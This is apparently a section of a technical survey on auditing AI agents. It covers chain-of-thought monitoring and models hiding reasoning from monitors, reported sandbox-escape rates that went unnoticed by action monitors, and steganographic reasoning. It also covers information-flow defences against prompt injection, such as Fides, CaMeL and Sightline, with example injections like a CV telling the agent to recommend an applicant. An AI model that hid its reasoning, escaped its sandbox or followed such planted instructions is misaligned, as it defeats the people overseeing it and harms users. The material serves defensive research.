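Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. In a *looped transformer*, for example, the network applies the same layers several times before it produces a token. Each extra round lets the model complete a longer chain of steps without writing them out, which directly weakens the depth limit. draganover notes that Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. If so, looping may help explain its gains on serial tasks, though its better predictions could also be responsible.

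OpenAI's November study also found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. This control affects what appears in the text, whereas capacity is how much the model can do without it. The chain of thought is least useful to a monitor when both increase, because the model then needs the text less and can leave more out of it.

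In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had surprisingly little of this control. Larger models had somewhat more, but control decreased with further training and with longer reasoning. The finding about further training seems to conflict with the November result, although the effect may depend on the kind of training. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described Astra as better at controlling its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. On other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

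The AI Security Institute similarly found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute gave no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

If less reasoning appears in the text, monitors have to rely more on what the agent does. The institute tested a monitor that saw only actions while models tried to escape simulated *sandboxes*, environments that restrict what a program can do. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A newer model, whose developer the institute did not name, escaped unnoticed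 in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The institute considers monitoring still useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Hidden from whom?

Capacity measures what can happen outside the text. A model could in principle also write reasoning whose real content other readers cannot recover, although OpenAI has seen no evidence of this in Astra. An auditor testing for this needs a definition of hidden content that does not depend on whether the text looks strange, because odd wording is sometimes harmless and a model could also hide content in ordinary wording.

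Classical definitions of steganography compare a suspicious message with a sample of innocent ones. This is circular for a model's reasoning, because assembling the sample requires already knowing which texts are innocent. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) compare readers instead of texts. The *receiver* may know how to decode the text, while the *sentinel*, a trusted reader of similar ability, does not. Both perform the same task, once with the text and once without it.

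The text's *usable information* for a reader is the improvement in that reader's best achievable score. The difference between the two readers is the *steganographic gap*:

gap = usable information for the receiver − usable information for the sentinel.

Suppose both readers answer 40% of some questions correctly without the text. With it, the receiver reaches 80% and the sentinel 50%. The text improves the receiver's accuracy by 40 percentage points and the sentinel's by 10, so the gap is 30 points, or three quarters of the receiver's improvement.

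This definition makes hidden content relative to an observer and a task. As Anwar and colleagues point out, a French text may contain a lot of information but be useless to readers who understand only English. The definition also does not require intent to deceive, so the gap would be positive if a model fell into a private shorthand during training. It would also be positive if the auditor chose a sentinel who was worse at the task, so the reliability of the result depends on how closely the two readers match in ability.

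An ideal observer who could run the model and interpret every number would learn nothing from the cached states that the prompt and the text don't already contain. A monitor that reads words can't use most of that information. Whether computation that bypasses the text is hidden therefore depends on which observer the auditor has in mind.

The gap can be zero even when the reasoning does not disclose its sources. The supplier agent's three sentences about price would help any competent reader predict an order for B, so the receiver and the sentinel would benefit equally. Neither would learn from those sentences that the remark about other firms had prompted them. The gap also leaves out influence that bypasses the text, because it measures only what readers can get from the words.

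## What can labels placed around the model guarantee?

A label tracker can work without interpreting what happens inside a model. The surrounding software has a complete record of the model's inputs, so the tracker can give every output the join of all the input labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues for controls of this general kind. It treats the model as an untrusted component and enforces policy outside it, because persistent attackers keep getting past models trained to ignore malicious text.

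### Labelled messages and a check before each action

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe Fides, a system they built at Microsoft mainly to stop *prompt injection*. In this attack, an agent follows instructions contained in text that it should only read, such as an email.

Every message in the agent's history carries a label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. The join of two lists of readers is the set of people who appear on both. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

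In the simplest version, the loop works as follows:

1. The software sends the model the whole history.
2. The model's reply, including any tool call, gets the join of all the labels in that history.
3. The software compares the tool call's label with a policy, and runs the call only if the policy allows it.
4. The result gets the join of the call's labels and the labels of whatever data the tool read, and the software adds it to the history.

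A typical policy has two rules. It allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the action's label is trusted, and it allows a call that sends information out only if every recipient is permitted to read that information. Neither rule depends on whether a text looks malicious, so an attacker can't get past them with clever wording.

However, a single untrusted email makes every later reply untrusted, so the agent cannot make payments for the rest of the task. This is an example of *label creep*, in which labels spread until nearly everything carries them and they no longer distinguish anything.

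### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

Fides reduces label creep by keeping untrusted results out of the main model's input. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the history, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If the user wants three emails forwarded to a colleague, the model can write a call that sends `emails_0` without reading the emails, and the software fills in the contents when it runs the call. The decision to send the message is still trusted even though the message body is untrusted, and a policy can allow that combination.

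When a task requires a model to read the data, Fides uses a second, *quarantined* model that has no access to tools, following a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Fides stores the quarantined model's answer in another variable and can restrict the answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no.

Suppose the user wants a calendar event created if any of the emails contains a meeting request. The main model has the quarantined model check for one and reads only its yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the main model passes to the calendar without reading its contents.

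An attacker can still corrupt the content that passes through these variables. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that instructs the quarantined model to write an empty summary, which the main model would then send on.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat tasks with attacks planted in the data. They compared it with a basic agent that reads everything directly. The completion rates below are averages over the four environments, measured without attacks.

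| Agent | Successful attacks (GPT-4o) | Tasks completed (GPT-4o) | Tasks completed (o1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| Fides, no policy checks | 21 | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Fides, with policy checks | 0 | 50.0% | 60.8% |

The policy checks stopped all the attacks for both agents, so hiding data helps by letting the agent do more work under the same checks. With GPT-4o, Fides completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent. With o1, which handled the variables better, it completed 16 points more. Fides still completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. On travel tasks with GPT-4o, it did worse than the basic agent with checks (41% against 73%), partly because the policy lets many travel tools run in an untrusted context anyway.

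The zeros in the table depend on how Costa and colleagues labelled the data and what they counted as an attack. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, but a company deploying an agent would have no list of the fields that attacks will target. They also left out attacks that only change what the agent tells the user, such as one that makes it recommend a particular destination. Fides doesn't try to prevent these attacks, which are the ones in the benchmark most like the remark in the supplier example.

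### Explicit secrecy and what it leaves out

Costa and colleagues prove that their labelled loop can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which rules out unwanted explicit flows but permits implicit ones. To test for it, take the steps that the agent actually carried out and treat them as a fixed program. Let g be the combined effect of those steps on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ and d₂ agree on all public data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) also agree on all public data.

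The program `y := x`, with `x` secret and `y` public, fails this test because its one step gives different results for different secrets. The program `if x then y := 1 else y := 0` passes. When `x` is 1, the program runs the step `y := 1`, which has the same effect whatever `x` is. A different `x` would have led to a different step, but the test doesn't account for this.

For an agent, this means that someone who can see which tools it calls may learn something about the secrets it has read. Noninterference would prevent that, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive. They say that in practice, once an agent had called any tool that might read secret data, it could no longer call any tool that might write publicly. For example, an agent that had checked a private calendar could not then post a meeting time on a public page. They accept the weaker property instead, as TaintDroid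 did. Their proof also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input.

One of the paper's example runs contains an implicit flow. The user asks the agent to add Alice to the chat channel with the fewest messages. The software hides each message's text in a variable, but the main model can still see how many variables each channel has. One channel returns an empty list, so the agent adds Alice to it. Anyone able to post in that channel could have changed the agent's choice, but the model's context was still labeled trusted because the software labeled the messages and not the message count.

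### How much can a yes-or-no answer decide?

An answer chosen from n possibilities carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. Fides can include the type of an answer in its label, and a policy may then let a yes or no from an untrusted source influence a consequential action. Costa and colleagues argue that such an answer is too small to be useful for prompt injection. If the main model reads only "yes" or "no" about a job application, hidden instructions in the application can't make the model email the payroll file to a stranger.

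Limiting how many bits the quarantined model can return prevents an attacker from adding new actions to the agent's plan, but doesn't protect a choice that the plan already contains. Suppose the agent asks the quarantined model whether each applicant meets the requirements, and makes an offer to the one who does. An applicant can hide text in their CV telling the model to answer "yes". That text influences only one bit, but the bit determines whether the applicant gets the offer.

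Small answers also add up. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases, enough to transmit any six-digit code. The type labels don't record this total. The join of two yes-or-no types is still yes-or-no, so twenty answers carry the same label as one. A developer who wanted to limit the total for a whole task would have to count the bits separately. Stealing a code this way would require the main model to ask a suspiciously well-chosen series of questions, but an agent that scores applications on twenty criteria would routinely take in that much untrusted information.

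The AgentDojo results provide no evidence about this method, since Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of the version they tested.

### Writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also separates a main model from a quarantined one, but its main model writes a program, which an interpreter runs while tracking labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) analyses this design. The main model doesn't read untrusted data directly when it writes the program, so a hostile web page can supply values but normally can't add steps.

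CaMeL is stricter than Fides about decisions that depend on secret data, because it uses a program-counter label. If a program sends an email only when an account balance exceeds some threshold, CaMeL blocks the email, even if its text contains nothing secret. However, CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL therefore leaks secrets through a version of Fenton's program from the 1970s. *SPA* (2026) instead checks a plan's steps in order before running the plan, and gives every step inside a branch or loop the label of the data that controls that branch or loop.

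Garby and colleagues found another leak outside the interpreter. When an attempt fails, ordinary software that doesn't track labels starts a new one. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and because the software can retry indefinitely, the whole secret can eventually leak.

The policy checks also make CaMeL much less useful. When Garby and colleagues reran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 32 of 48 runs without the checks and 18 with them. They cite a similar drop in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), where a different system completed 8 of 21 workplace-chat tasks, down from 15.

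Their own agent, Randori, runs in a programming language for which they prove probabilistic noninterference, except for what a program reveals by failing to finish. It first tests its plan in a simulated world, so that error messages from real data can't influence the plan. With GPT-5.2 and its checks always on, Randori succeeded in 36 of 48 runs. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

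Noninterference thus seems more compatible with useful work than Costa and colleagues suggested, but Randori is useful partly because its plans can endorse untrusted data, which exempts that data from the guarantee that untrusted data has no influence. The guarantee for secrets holds with or without endorsement. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, successful runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another, and the attack on the payment file no longer worked.

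Labels also contribute less to these security results than it appears from the totals. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack requires a tool call or file that a plan for the user's task would never include. Writing the plan before reading the data is generally enough to defeat those attacks, even without labels.

### Dropping the labels of inputs that did not matter

Giving the model less to read can also keep labels from spreading. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues propagate only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. Costa and colleagues describe the method as looking for a smaller set of inputs that gives a similar response, then generating the response again from that set alone. In more than 85% of cases in agent tests, the method improved on a baseline in which the model predicted the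 label by introspection.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, estimate that this method needs 16 to 64 extra model calls when the lattice has four to six levels. In their own system, a *screener* picks out, in one step, the parts of the history that seem relevant to the next action. The software joins the labels of those parts, then blanks out everything with a more restrictive label before the model writes its reply. If the resulting action would break the policy, the system asks the user to confirm it.

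The screener is either a language model acting as a judge or a small network that uses attention scores. If it overlooks a page that the agent needs, the agent may fail at its task, but it can't follow instructions on a page it never sees. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a screener's mistakes can't compromise security, which is nearly right. However, the screener reads the untrusted text when it decides what to blank out, so an attacker could still influence whether the model sees the untrusted material. With only two labels, that influence is limited to one bit per reply.

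In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, the system stopped every attack that violated its policy. Under attack, it completed almost as many tasks as an undefended agent, losing less than 1% with the judge and 3% with the attention-based screener. Without attacks, the losses were 10% and 7.4%. One attack was not tracked because it was in text the user had written, which was labeled as trusted.

Zhong and colleagues also tested the labels' accuracy on 37 tasks involving private data. The judge produced exactly the right label for about 70% of tool calls, and the attention-based screener for about 57%. Labeling every call as using all the private data was also right for about 57%, so the screener's labels were poor evidence of which data the agent had used.

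Both methods guarantee that the omitted pages could not have directly influenced the new reply, but they don't establish whether those pages influenced the original one. Siddiqui and colleagues' test for similar responses could also miss an influence that matters, because an order from A and an order from B may be equally good responses to the same request.

### How far do labels spread?

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured label creep in a simulation of several agents working together, without language models. In most of the experiments, each simulated task consisted of 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. Certain calls introduced a sensitive label, and any agent that received or passed on labelled information kept the label until the task ended. The paper defines lost usefulness as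 the share of calls that introduce the label or run under it, so with 4 sensitive calls out of 20, the loss is always at least 20%.

They compared different arrangements of five agents with an ideal one, in which each agent had a direct link to every agent whose results it needed. With four sensitive calls, passing messages through a central agent added about 5 percentage points to the loss, a hierarchy added about 4, and a ring added about 3. Linking every agent to every other did as well as the ideal.

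Spreading the same work over more agents reduced the loss, because each agent's separate memory helped contain the labels. But when every agent is linked to every other, 5 agents have 10 links to monitor and 20 agents have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduced the loss.

Even the ideal arrangement lost some usefulness. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone can't prevent label creep and that developers also need ways to declassify data. That conclusion follows largely from their assumptions, since nothing in the simulation removes a label. They also count every call that runs under a sensitive label as a loss, even if a real policy would allow it. The effect of the arrangement is more informative. At this setting, it was only a few percentage points.

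Some of the spread of labels is justified because the data does influence the output. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined calls to language models from more than 2,000 families of open-source projects and found that 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. Giving every output the labels of all its inputs was therefore right for most inputs to a single call, but the unnecessary labels can accumulate over a long task. Ordinary software adds more unnecessary labels. For example, *Flowsh* (2026), a label-tracking command shell for agents, adds a file's label to the output even if the command opened the file without reading it.

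A person can also stop taint from spreading by endorsing data. The agent in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) receives the labels and policies in advance, so it can plan around the restrictions and ask the user to endorse a piece of data before reading it. If it opens one untrusted variable without an endorsement, its whole context becomes untrusted, and keeping the other variables hidden no longer helps it act without asking the user.

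### What a label tells an auditor

If the supplier agent runs on the simplest version of Fides and reads the page with the remark about other firms before writing its reasoning, the reasoning and the order both inherit the page's label. They get the same label whether the remark decided the order, only made B more likely or had no effect, and whether or not the reasoning mentioned it. The label correctly records that the page could have influenced the order, but an auditor can't use it to tell whether the remark did influence the order or whether the reasoning disclosed that influence.

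A missing label is more informative. If the agent placed the order before opening the page, the order doesn't carry the page's label, and the auditor can rule out the page without running the agent again. A monitor that reads only the reasoning can't rule it out. The auditor still has to trust that the initial labels were right and that the software tracked every path information could take, including indirect ones such as the number of messages in a channel. Endorsements need a separate log, because an action based on endorsed data has the same clean label as one that no untrusted data influenced.

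Labels that list individual sources can also greatly reduce how many times an auditor has to re-run the agents. Suppose several agents read twelve pages between them, and the label on the final order lists only three. To test every combination of pages that might have influenced the order, the auditor would need to remove 7 different sets of pages instead of 4,095. But if the agents share a memory, the label may soon list all twelve pages, and the auditor would have to test all 4,095 sets.

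## Can the flow of information be measured inside the model?

A label applied outside the model records that a page could have influenced an order. An auditor with access to the model's internal computation can try to measure how much the page actually influenced the order, without running the agent again. Two tools from 2026, GIF and Sightline, take this approach.

### From labels to bits

*Quantitative information flow* replaces the yes-or-no label with a number of bits. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), gives the basic accounting rule:

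initial uncertainty = information leaked + remaining uncertainty.

Suppose a secret is a random 32-bit number and a program publishes the number's last five bits. An observer starts with 32 bits of uncertainty and ends with 27, so the program leaks 5 bits. A deterministic program leaks zero bits exactly when it satisfies noninterference.

Researchers can also estimate such numbers for individual runs of ordinary software. McCamant and Ernst, in *Quantitative information flow as network flow capacity*, treat a run as a network of pipes and compute the largest possible flow from the secret inputs to the public outputs. The method accounts for implicit flows through branches and gives a bound such as 17 bits, where a taint tracker would report only that the output is tainted.

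The number of bits leaked can also misstate how exposed a secret is. In a pair of examples adapted from Smith, two programs each receive a random 64-bit secret. The first publishes the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise publishes the number 1, which leaks about 8.2 bits on average. The second always publishes the secret's last 9 bits, so it leaks more by this measure. But the first program reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while an observer of the second always has to guess the other 55 bits. Smith therefore prefers a measure based on the chance of guessing the secret in one try.

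### Changing a source very slightly

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), short for Geometric Information Flow, applies this idea to language models. A model first turns each token into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. If someone added a little random noise to the embeddings of one passage and left the rest of the input alone, the model's next token might reveal something about that noise. The flow from the passage is the number of bits it would reveal. If the noise hardly changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens, the flow is small.

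Computing this exactly would mean averaging the model's output over all possible noise. GIF uses a simpler mathematical model that behaves the same way when the noise is very small, and for which the answer has a formula:

score = ½ log₂ det(I + τM).

- τ is the variance of the noise, which sets how large the changes are.
- M is a table of numbers (a matrix) that describes how strongly the next-token probabilities respond to noise in each direction. It equals JᵀWᵀFWJ. J says how the model's last internal state responds to the embeddings, W turns that state into a raw score for every possible token, and F says how changes in the raw scores affect the probabilities.
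- I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It makes the score zero when M is zero.
- det is the determinant. Here it multiplies together the contributions of independent directions, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the sensitivities in those independent directions (the eigenvalues of M), the score is

½ log₂(1 + τλ₁) + ½ log₂(1 + τλ₂) + …

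With τ = 0.01, a direction with a sensitivity of 300 adds ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. One with a sensitivity of 1,500 adds 2 bits, and one with no sensitivity adds nothing.

In the paper's main example, an agent screens job applicants for an employer who wants at least five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript, but the CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant regardless, at a salary of $200,000, and the agent follows it. GIF measures 82 bits flowing into the recommendation from the planted instruction, 27 from the employer's criteria and 16 from everything else. Ordinary labels can't rank the three sources this way.

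The size of the numbers is harder to interpret. The 82 bits measure how much the text of the recommendation would reveal about random noise in the embeddings. They can't be the instruction's contribution to the decision, because a decision to recommend or reject carries at most one bit. They also can't be compared with the 0.12 bits in the supplier example, which measured how much the order reveals about whether the remark was on the page.

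### What the soundness theorem covers

Štorek and colleagues prove that GIF does not underestimate the flow when the noise is small enough, and they checked the proof by computer in the Lean language. In symbols,

true flow ≤ score + (an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero).

The proof compares the model's output under noise with its output on the original input. The exact definition uses the average output under noise as the reference, and replacing that average with the original output can only raise the estimate. For very small noise, the result is close to τ/2 times the sum of the sensitivities. The logarithmic formula differs from this value by an amount of order τ², which is included in the error term. The proof assumes that the model's internal state changes smoothly near the actual input.

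The theorem gives no fixed value of τ below which the error is negligible. More importantly, it does not bound the effect of replacing the supplier remark with a neutral sentence, because that replacement is a large change to the embeddings. GIF covers only small changes to the source's actual content, whereas noninterference covers every content the source could have.

The working tool also doesn't compute the logarithmic score, which would take thousands of backward passes through the model for each output token. Instead, it estimates the sum of the sensitivities by sending a few random vectors through the model and back. In a check on 150 tokens, even the setting that used the least computation ranked the input tokens almost exactly as the full calculation did, with a correlation of 0.96. The scores themselves were less accurate, with a relative error of 63% at that setting and 36% at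 the one that used the most computation. An auditor can therefore trust the ranking more than the number of bits.

### GIF on agent benchmarks

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on runs by six models, using AgentDojo, another prompt-injection benchmark called MSB, and AgentDAM, which tests whether agents leak private data. They checked whether the planted or private text ranks higher among the influences on an agent's actions when the agent breaks the policy than when it doesn't. The table shows how often a run with a violation scored above a run without one, counting the 50 highest-ranked input tokens, where guessing would give 50%.

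| Method | AgentDojo | MSB | AgentDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 91% | 92% | 75% |
| Gradient of the chosen token only | 90% | 92% | 74% |
| Attention, following Zhong and colleagues | 84% | 76% | 57% |

GIF clearly beat the attention method, but a much simpler method, which measures only how the chosen token's probability responds to each input token, did almost as well. GIF's fuller calculation, which the theorem covers, added at most a percentage point on this metric.

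GIF can also select evidence for a monitor. In another test, it selected up to three influential passages and highlighted them in a short extract. A language model then read the extract and allowed or denied the action. The model did 0.97 to 1.22 times as well as when it read the whole record. With one highlighted passage, it used 27% to 37% as many tokens on the two prompt-injection benchmarks.

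A measure of influence can be more informative than a record of successful attacks. In one AgentDojo case, a planted message contained instructions for an agent to send the contents of someone's email to an attacker. The agent wrote to the attacker's address but sent the wrong contents, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. But GIF attributed 31% of the information flow into the address to the planted message.

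In another case, an agent turned a user's private notes into a public Reddit comment that included a neighbour's name but not the home address. GIF measured zero flow from the address, which Štorek and colleagues present as certifying that it did not flow. The agent didn't copy the address, but it might have written a vaguer comment because the notes contained an address. A small change to the house number would not reveal such an implicit flow.

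### Attention as a path for taint

Sightline starts from the fact that attention is the only operation in a standard Transformer that moves information between token positions; all the others work on each position separately. Xu and colleagues prove that when a position changes slightly, the effect passed on by an *attention head* (one of many attention operations that run in parallel in a layer) is limited by how much attention the head pays to that position. If no later position attends to a web page, either directly or through a chain of other positions, a small change to the page has no first-order effect on the order, meaning no effect proportional to the size of the change.

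This is close to taint tracking, with labels spreading through attention. However, attention usually gives every earlier position at least a tiny weight, so a tracker that followed every path would taint nearly everything, just as the labels around the model do. To remove any labels, Sightline has to separate the paths that matter from those that don't.

The amount of attention can't settle this by itself. A head can attend strongly to a token and then add nothing to the output because of it, as may happen with punctuation that separates two parts of a prompt. A source that gets almost no attention can also determine the output. Xu and colleagues construct an example in which a head divides its attention between a source and a default token. The source has a value *u* of 1 or −1, and its share of the attention is

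1 / (1 + e^(−20u)).

If *u* is −1, the source gets about two billionths of the attention, and the output follows the default token. If *u* were 1, the source would get nearly all the attention and the output would change. The recorded run shows almost no attention to the source, even though the source's value caused the attention to go elsewhere. Xu and colleagues compare this to a branch that a program does not take, the same mechanism that hid the secret in Fenton's program.

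They found nothing this extreme in their data. Each of the 11,746 sources they labeled as used by the model Qwen3-8B received at least 1% of the attention of at least 11 of the model's 1,152 heads.

Some newer models replace most of their attention layers with state-space layers, which keep a running summary of the text. A token can affect the output by making such a layer discard earlier parts of its summary, even if the model later uses little or none of the token itself. Nemotron 3 Nano, one of the four models tested, has only 4 attention layers out of 42, so Sightline can observe only some of the paths through it.

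### Why gradients and deletions miss real influence

Methods like GIF rely on *gradients*, which measure how the output responds to a very small change in the input. Xu and colleagues prove that gradients shrink towards zero as the model becomes certain of its output. If the model gives its chosen token a probability of *p*, the upper bound on the gradient's size contains the factor 1 − *p*.

Their numerical example fits the supplier case. Suppose the remark has a value *u* of 1 if it favours B and −1 if it favours A, and the odds of B against A are e^(20u) to 1. With *u* = 1:

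- The probability of A is 1 − *p* ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁹.
- The gradient of log *p* is 20 × (1 − *p*) ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁸.
- The sensitivity that GIF uses is 400 × *p*(1 − *p*) ≈ 8.2 × 10⁻⁷.

With τ = 0.01, GIF's formula gives about six billionths of a bit. But if the remark had favoured A, the agent would have ordered from A. If both versions of the remark are equally likely, the order reveals a full bit about which one was on the page. This doesn't contradict GIF's theorem, because the noise in the theorem is far too small to turn *u* = 1 into *u* = −1.

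Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B was so confident in one in five of its outputs that it left less than 1% of the probability to other tokens. An agent that has just written "so I will order from B" is probably also close to certain about the supplier's name in the tool call, where an auditor would want to measure influence. On the most confident fifth of outputs, an adapted and stronger version of GIF ranked used sources above unused ones 63% to 75% of the time, compared with 91% to 96% for Sightline.

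Deleting a source avoids this problem because the output changes if that source decided it. But deletion fails when the same content appears twice. If the remark about other firms is on a web page and also in the search tool's summary, the order may stay the same when either copy is deleted alone, and the auditor would see an effect only after deleting both. Xu and colleagues tested this by adding two extra copies of a source to prompts. Single deletions then ranked the source above irrelevant text between 54% and 69% of the time, down from at least 93%, while Sightline did so at least 99% of the time.

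An agent's reasoning can contain another copy of a remark from the page. If the agent has written that most similar firms choose B, an auditor who deletes the remark from the page but keeps the reasoning may see no change in the order.

### Sightline's calibrated miss rate

For each attention head, Sightline records the average attention from the output to a source, the highest attention at any point, and the source's share of the attention to the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, this gives 3,456 numbers per source. A statistical model trained on labelled examples combines these numbers into a score. Averaging the heads within each layer made Sightline 7 to 14 points less accurate, which may help explain why cruder attention methods do poorly.

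Sightline then sets a threshold and drops the labels of sources that score below it. Suppose 999 software projects each supply one source that is known to have been used, and the threshold is the tenth-lowest of their scores. If a used source from a new project is chosen in the same way, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of scoring below the threshold is therefore at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This limit holds for any scoring method, but a poor method needs such a low threshold that it can drop very few labels.

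Xu and colleagues tested this with four models on prompts they had collected from open-source projects, using a language model to fill in the input values from the surrounding code. At a miss rate of about 1%, Sightline removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the spurious flows, meaning labels from sources that the output didn't use. The best of seven other methods removed 22.4% to 37.7%, depending on the model, and GIF removed at most about 12%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages GIF because it measures the effect of small changes, while the labels record visible use of a source.

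The 1% is an average, and the misses are spread unevenly. In a separate analysis that allowed a 5% miss rate overall, Sightline missed 10.1% of the used sources in the most confident fifth of outputs. Setting a separate threshold for each level of confidence corrected this with a small trade-off. The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. An attacker who looks for wording that Sightline misses would break that assumption.

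In the agent experiment, Xu and colleagues replayed AgentDojo runs in which a Qwen3-8B agent was under attack, and compared the methods on 120 tool-calling steps. With a 5% miss rate allowed, Sightline removed half of the label creep, and the next-best method removed 38.3%. They also applied a policy like that of Fides, which blocks consequential calls with untrusted labels, and it blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. With so few calls, the true failure rate could be as high as about 8%. The benchmark's attacks are also older than Sightline, so they don't test deliberate evasion.

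### Using these tools to audit reasoning

Both tools keep the recorded words fixed while they measure. Applying GIF to the supplier's name in the order estimates how a small change to the remark would affect that name if the reasoning text stayed the same. This is a small-change version of the swap test, so a high score suggests influence that bypasses the reasoning text. An auditor can also apply GIF to the words of the reasoning to see whether the remark helped shape them. The auditor could then re-run the agent only for sources that score high but that the reasoning never names.

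It is less clear how well Sightline would work on reasoning, because Xu and colleagues turned off written reasoning in their tests. Sightline also records only direct attention from the output to a source. On Qwen3-8B, this direct path accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of removing a source. The share could be much lower when hundreds of words of reasoning come between the source and the order.

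Neither tool separates the words of the reasoning from the information in the model's cached states at the same positions. *MEMENTO* (2026) provides evidence that this information can matter a great deal. It used a version of Qwen3-8B that writes a short summary after each block of reasoning and then loses access to the block. When the researchers kept the words of the summaries but recomputed their cached states without the blocks, the model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. This model had learned to work from its summaries, so an ordinary model may rely less on its cached states.

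*Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) found a related effect in models that drop old text from their cache as they read. A model could still identify a code as the requested answer after dropping the instruction that defined it, because it had processed the code while the instruction was still in the cache. A model given only the remaining text could not do so reliably.

Sightline's training labels are also a problem for this use. Three language models read each prompt and output and decided whether the output "visibly reflects" the source. Xu and colleagues took this approach from an earlier paper, *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which classifies how inputs show up in outputs for software that calls language models. *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* treats the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" as fully blocked in one example because the output shows no trace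 of it, although the prompt may well have affected the tone of the answer.

Like any monitor of a single run, the three labelling models can't determine whether the remark changed the outcome of a close decision. If they wrongly label it as having made no difference, Sightline learns to ignore the kind of attention the remark received. The 1% miss rate would not include this error, because it covers only influence that the models labelled.

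In a small test using re-runs, Xu and colleagues examined 84 sources for which one substitute value left the output unchanged but another changed it. Sightline detected 79.8% of them. These were hard cases, because a re-run with only one substitute could have missed the influence, but the sample included only sources that the labelling models had already marked as used.

Both tools also work nearly as well when the measurements are made with a model other than the one being audited. In the GIF tests, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters detected violations almost as well as one about 200 times larger. The tools can therefore run with less computation and be applied to closed models. This result also suggests that they mostly detect connections that different models would find in the same text, so they may miss an influence specific to the audited model.

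### An experiment to separate words from internal states

The bypass score in *Bypassing the Rationale* comes close to measuring the flow of information inside the model. It compares how much the answer worsens when researchers interfere with the model at the positions of the reasoning and at control positions. If interfering at the reasoning positions causes a drop of 0.6 and interfering at the control positions causes a drop of 0.2, the dependence on the reasoning is (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5, and the bypass score is also 0.5. But the model's internal state at a reasoning position reflects both the word there and information from earlier text, so the score can't separate their effects.

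An auditor with full access to the model could mix cached states to separate the remark's direct influence on the order from its influence through the reasoning's internal states. The auditor would prepare two prompts that are identical except that one contains the remark and the other a neutral sentence with the same number of tokens. After each prompt, the auditor would add the same saved reasoning, word for word, and have the model compute its internal states. The auditor would then combine each version of the prompt's states with each version of the reasoning's states, and have the model produce the order from each of the four combinations.

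The table shows invented counts of orders for B out of 100, using reasoning saved from runs without the remark. The 40 and the 46 are the same as in the earlier swap test.

| Internal states at the reasoning words | Prompt states without the remark | Prompt states with the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Computed without the remark | 40 | 41 |
| Computed with the remark | 44 | 46 |

An ordinary swap test would show only the total increase from 40 to 46. Here, 4 of those 6 points come from the states at the reasoning words alone, 1 comes from the prompt's states alone, and the last appears only when both carry the remark.

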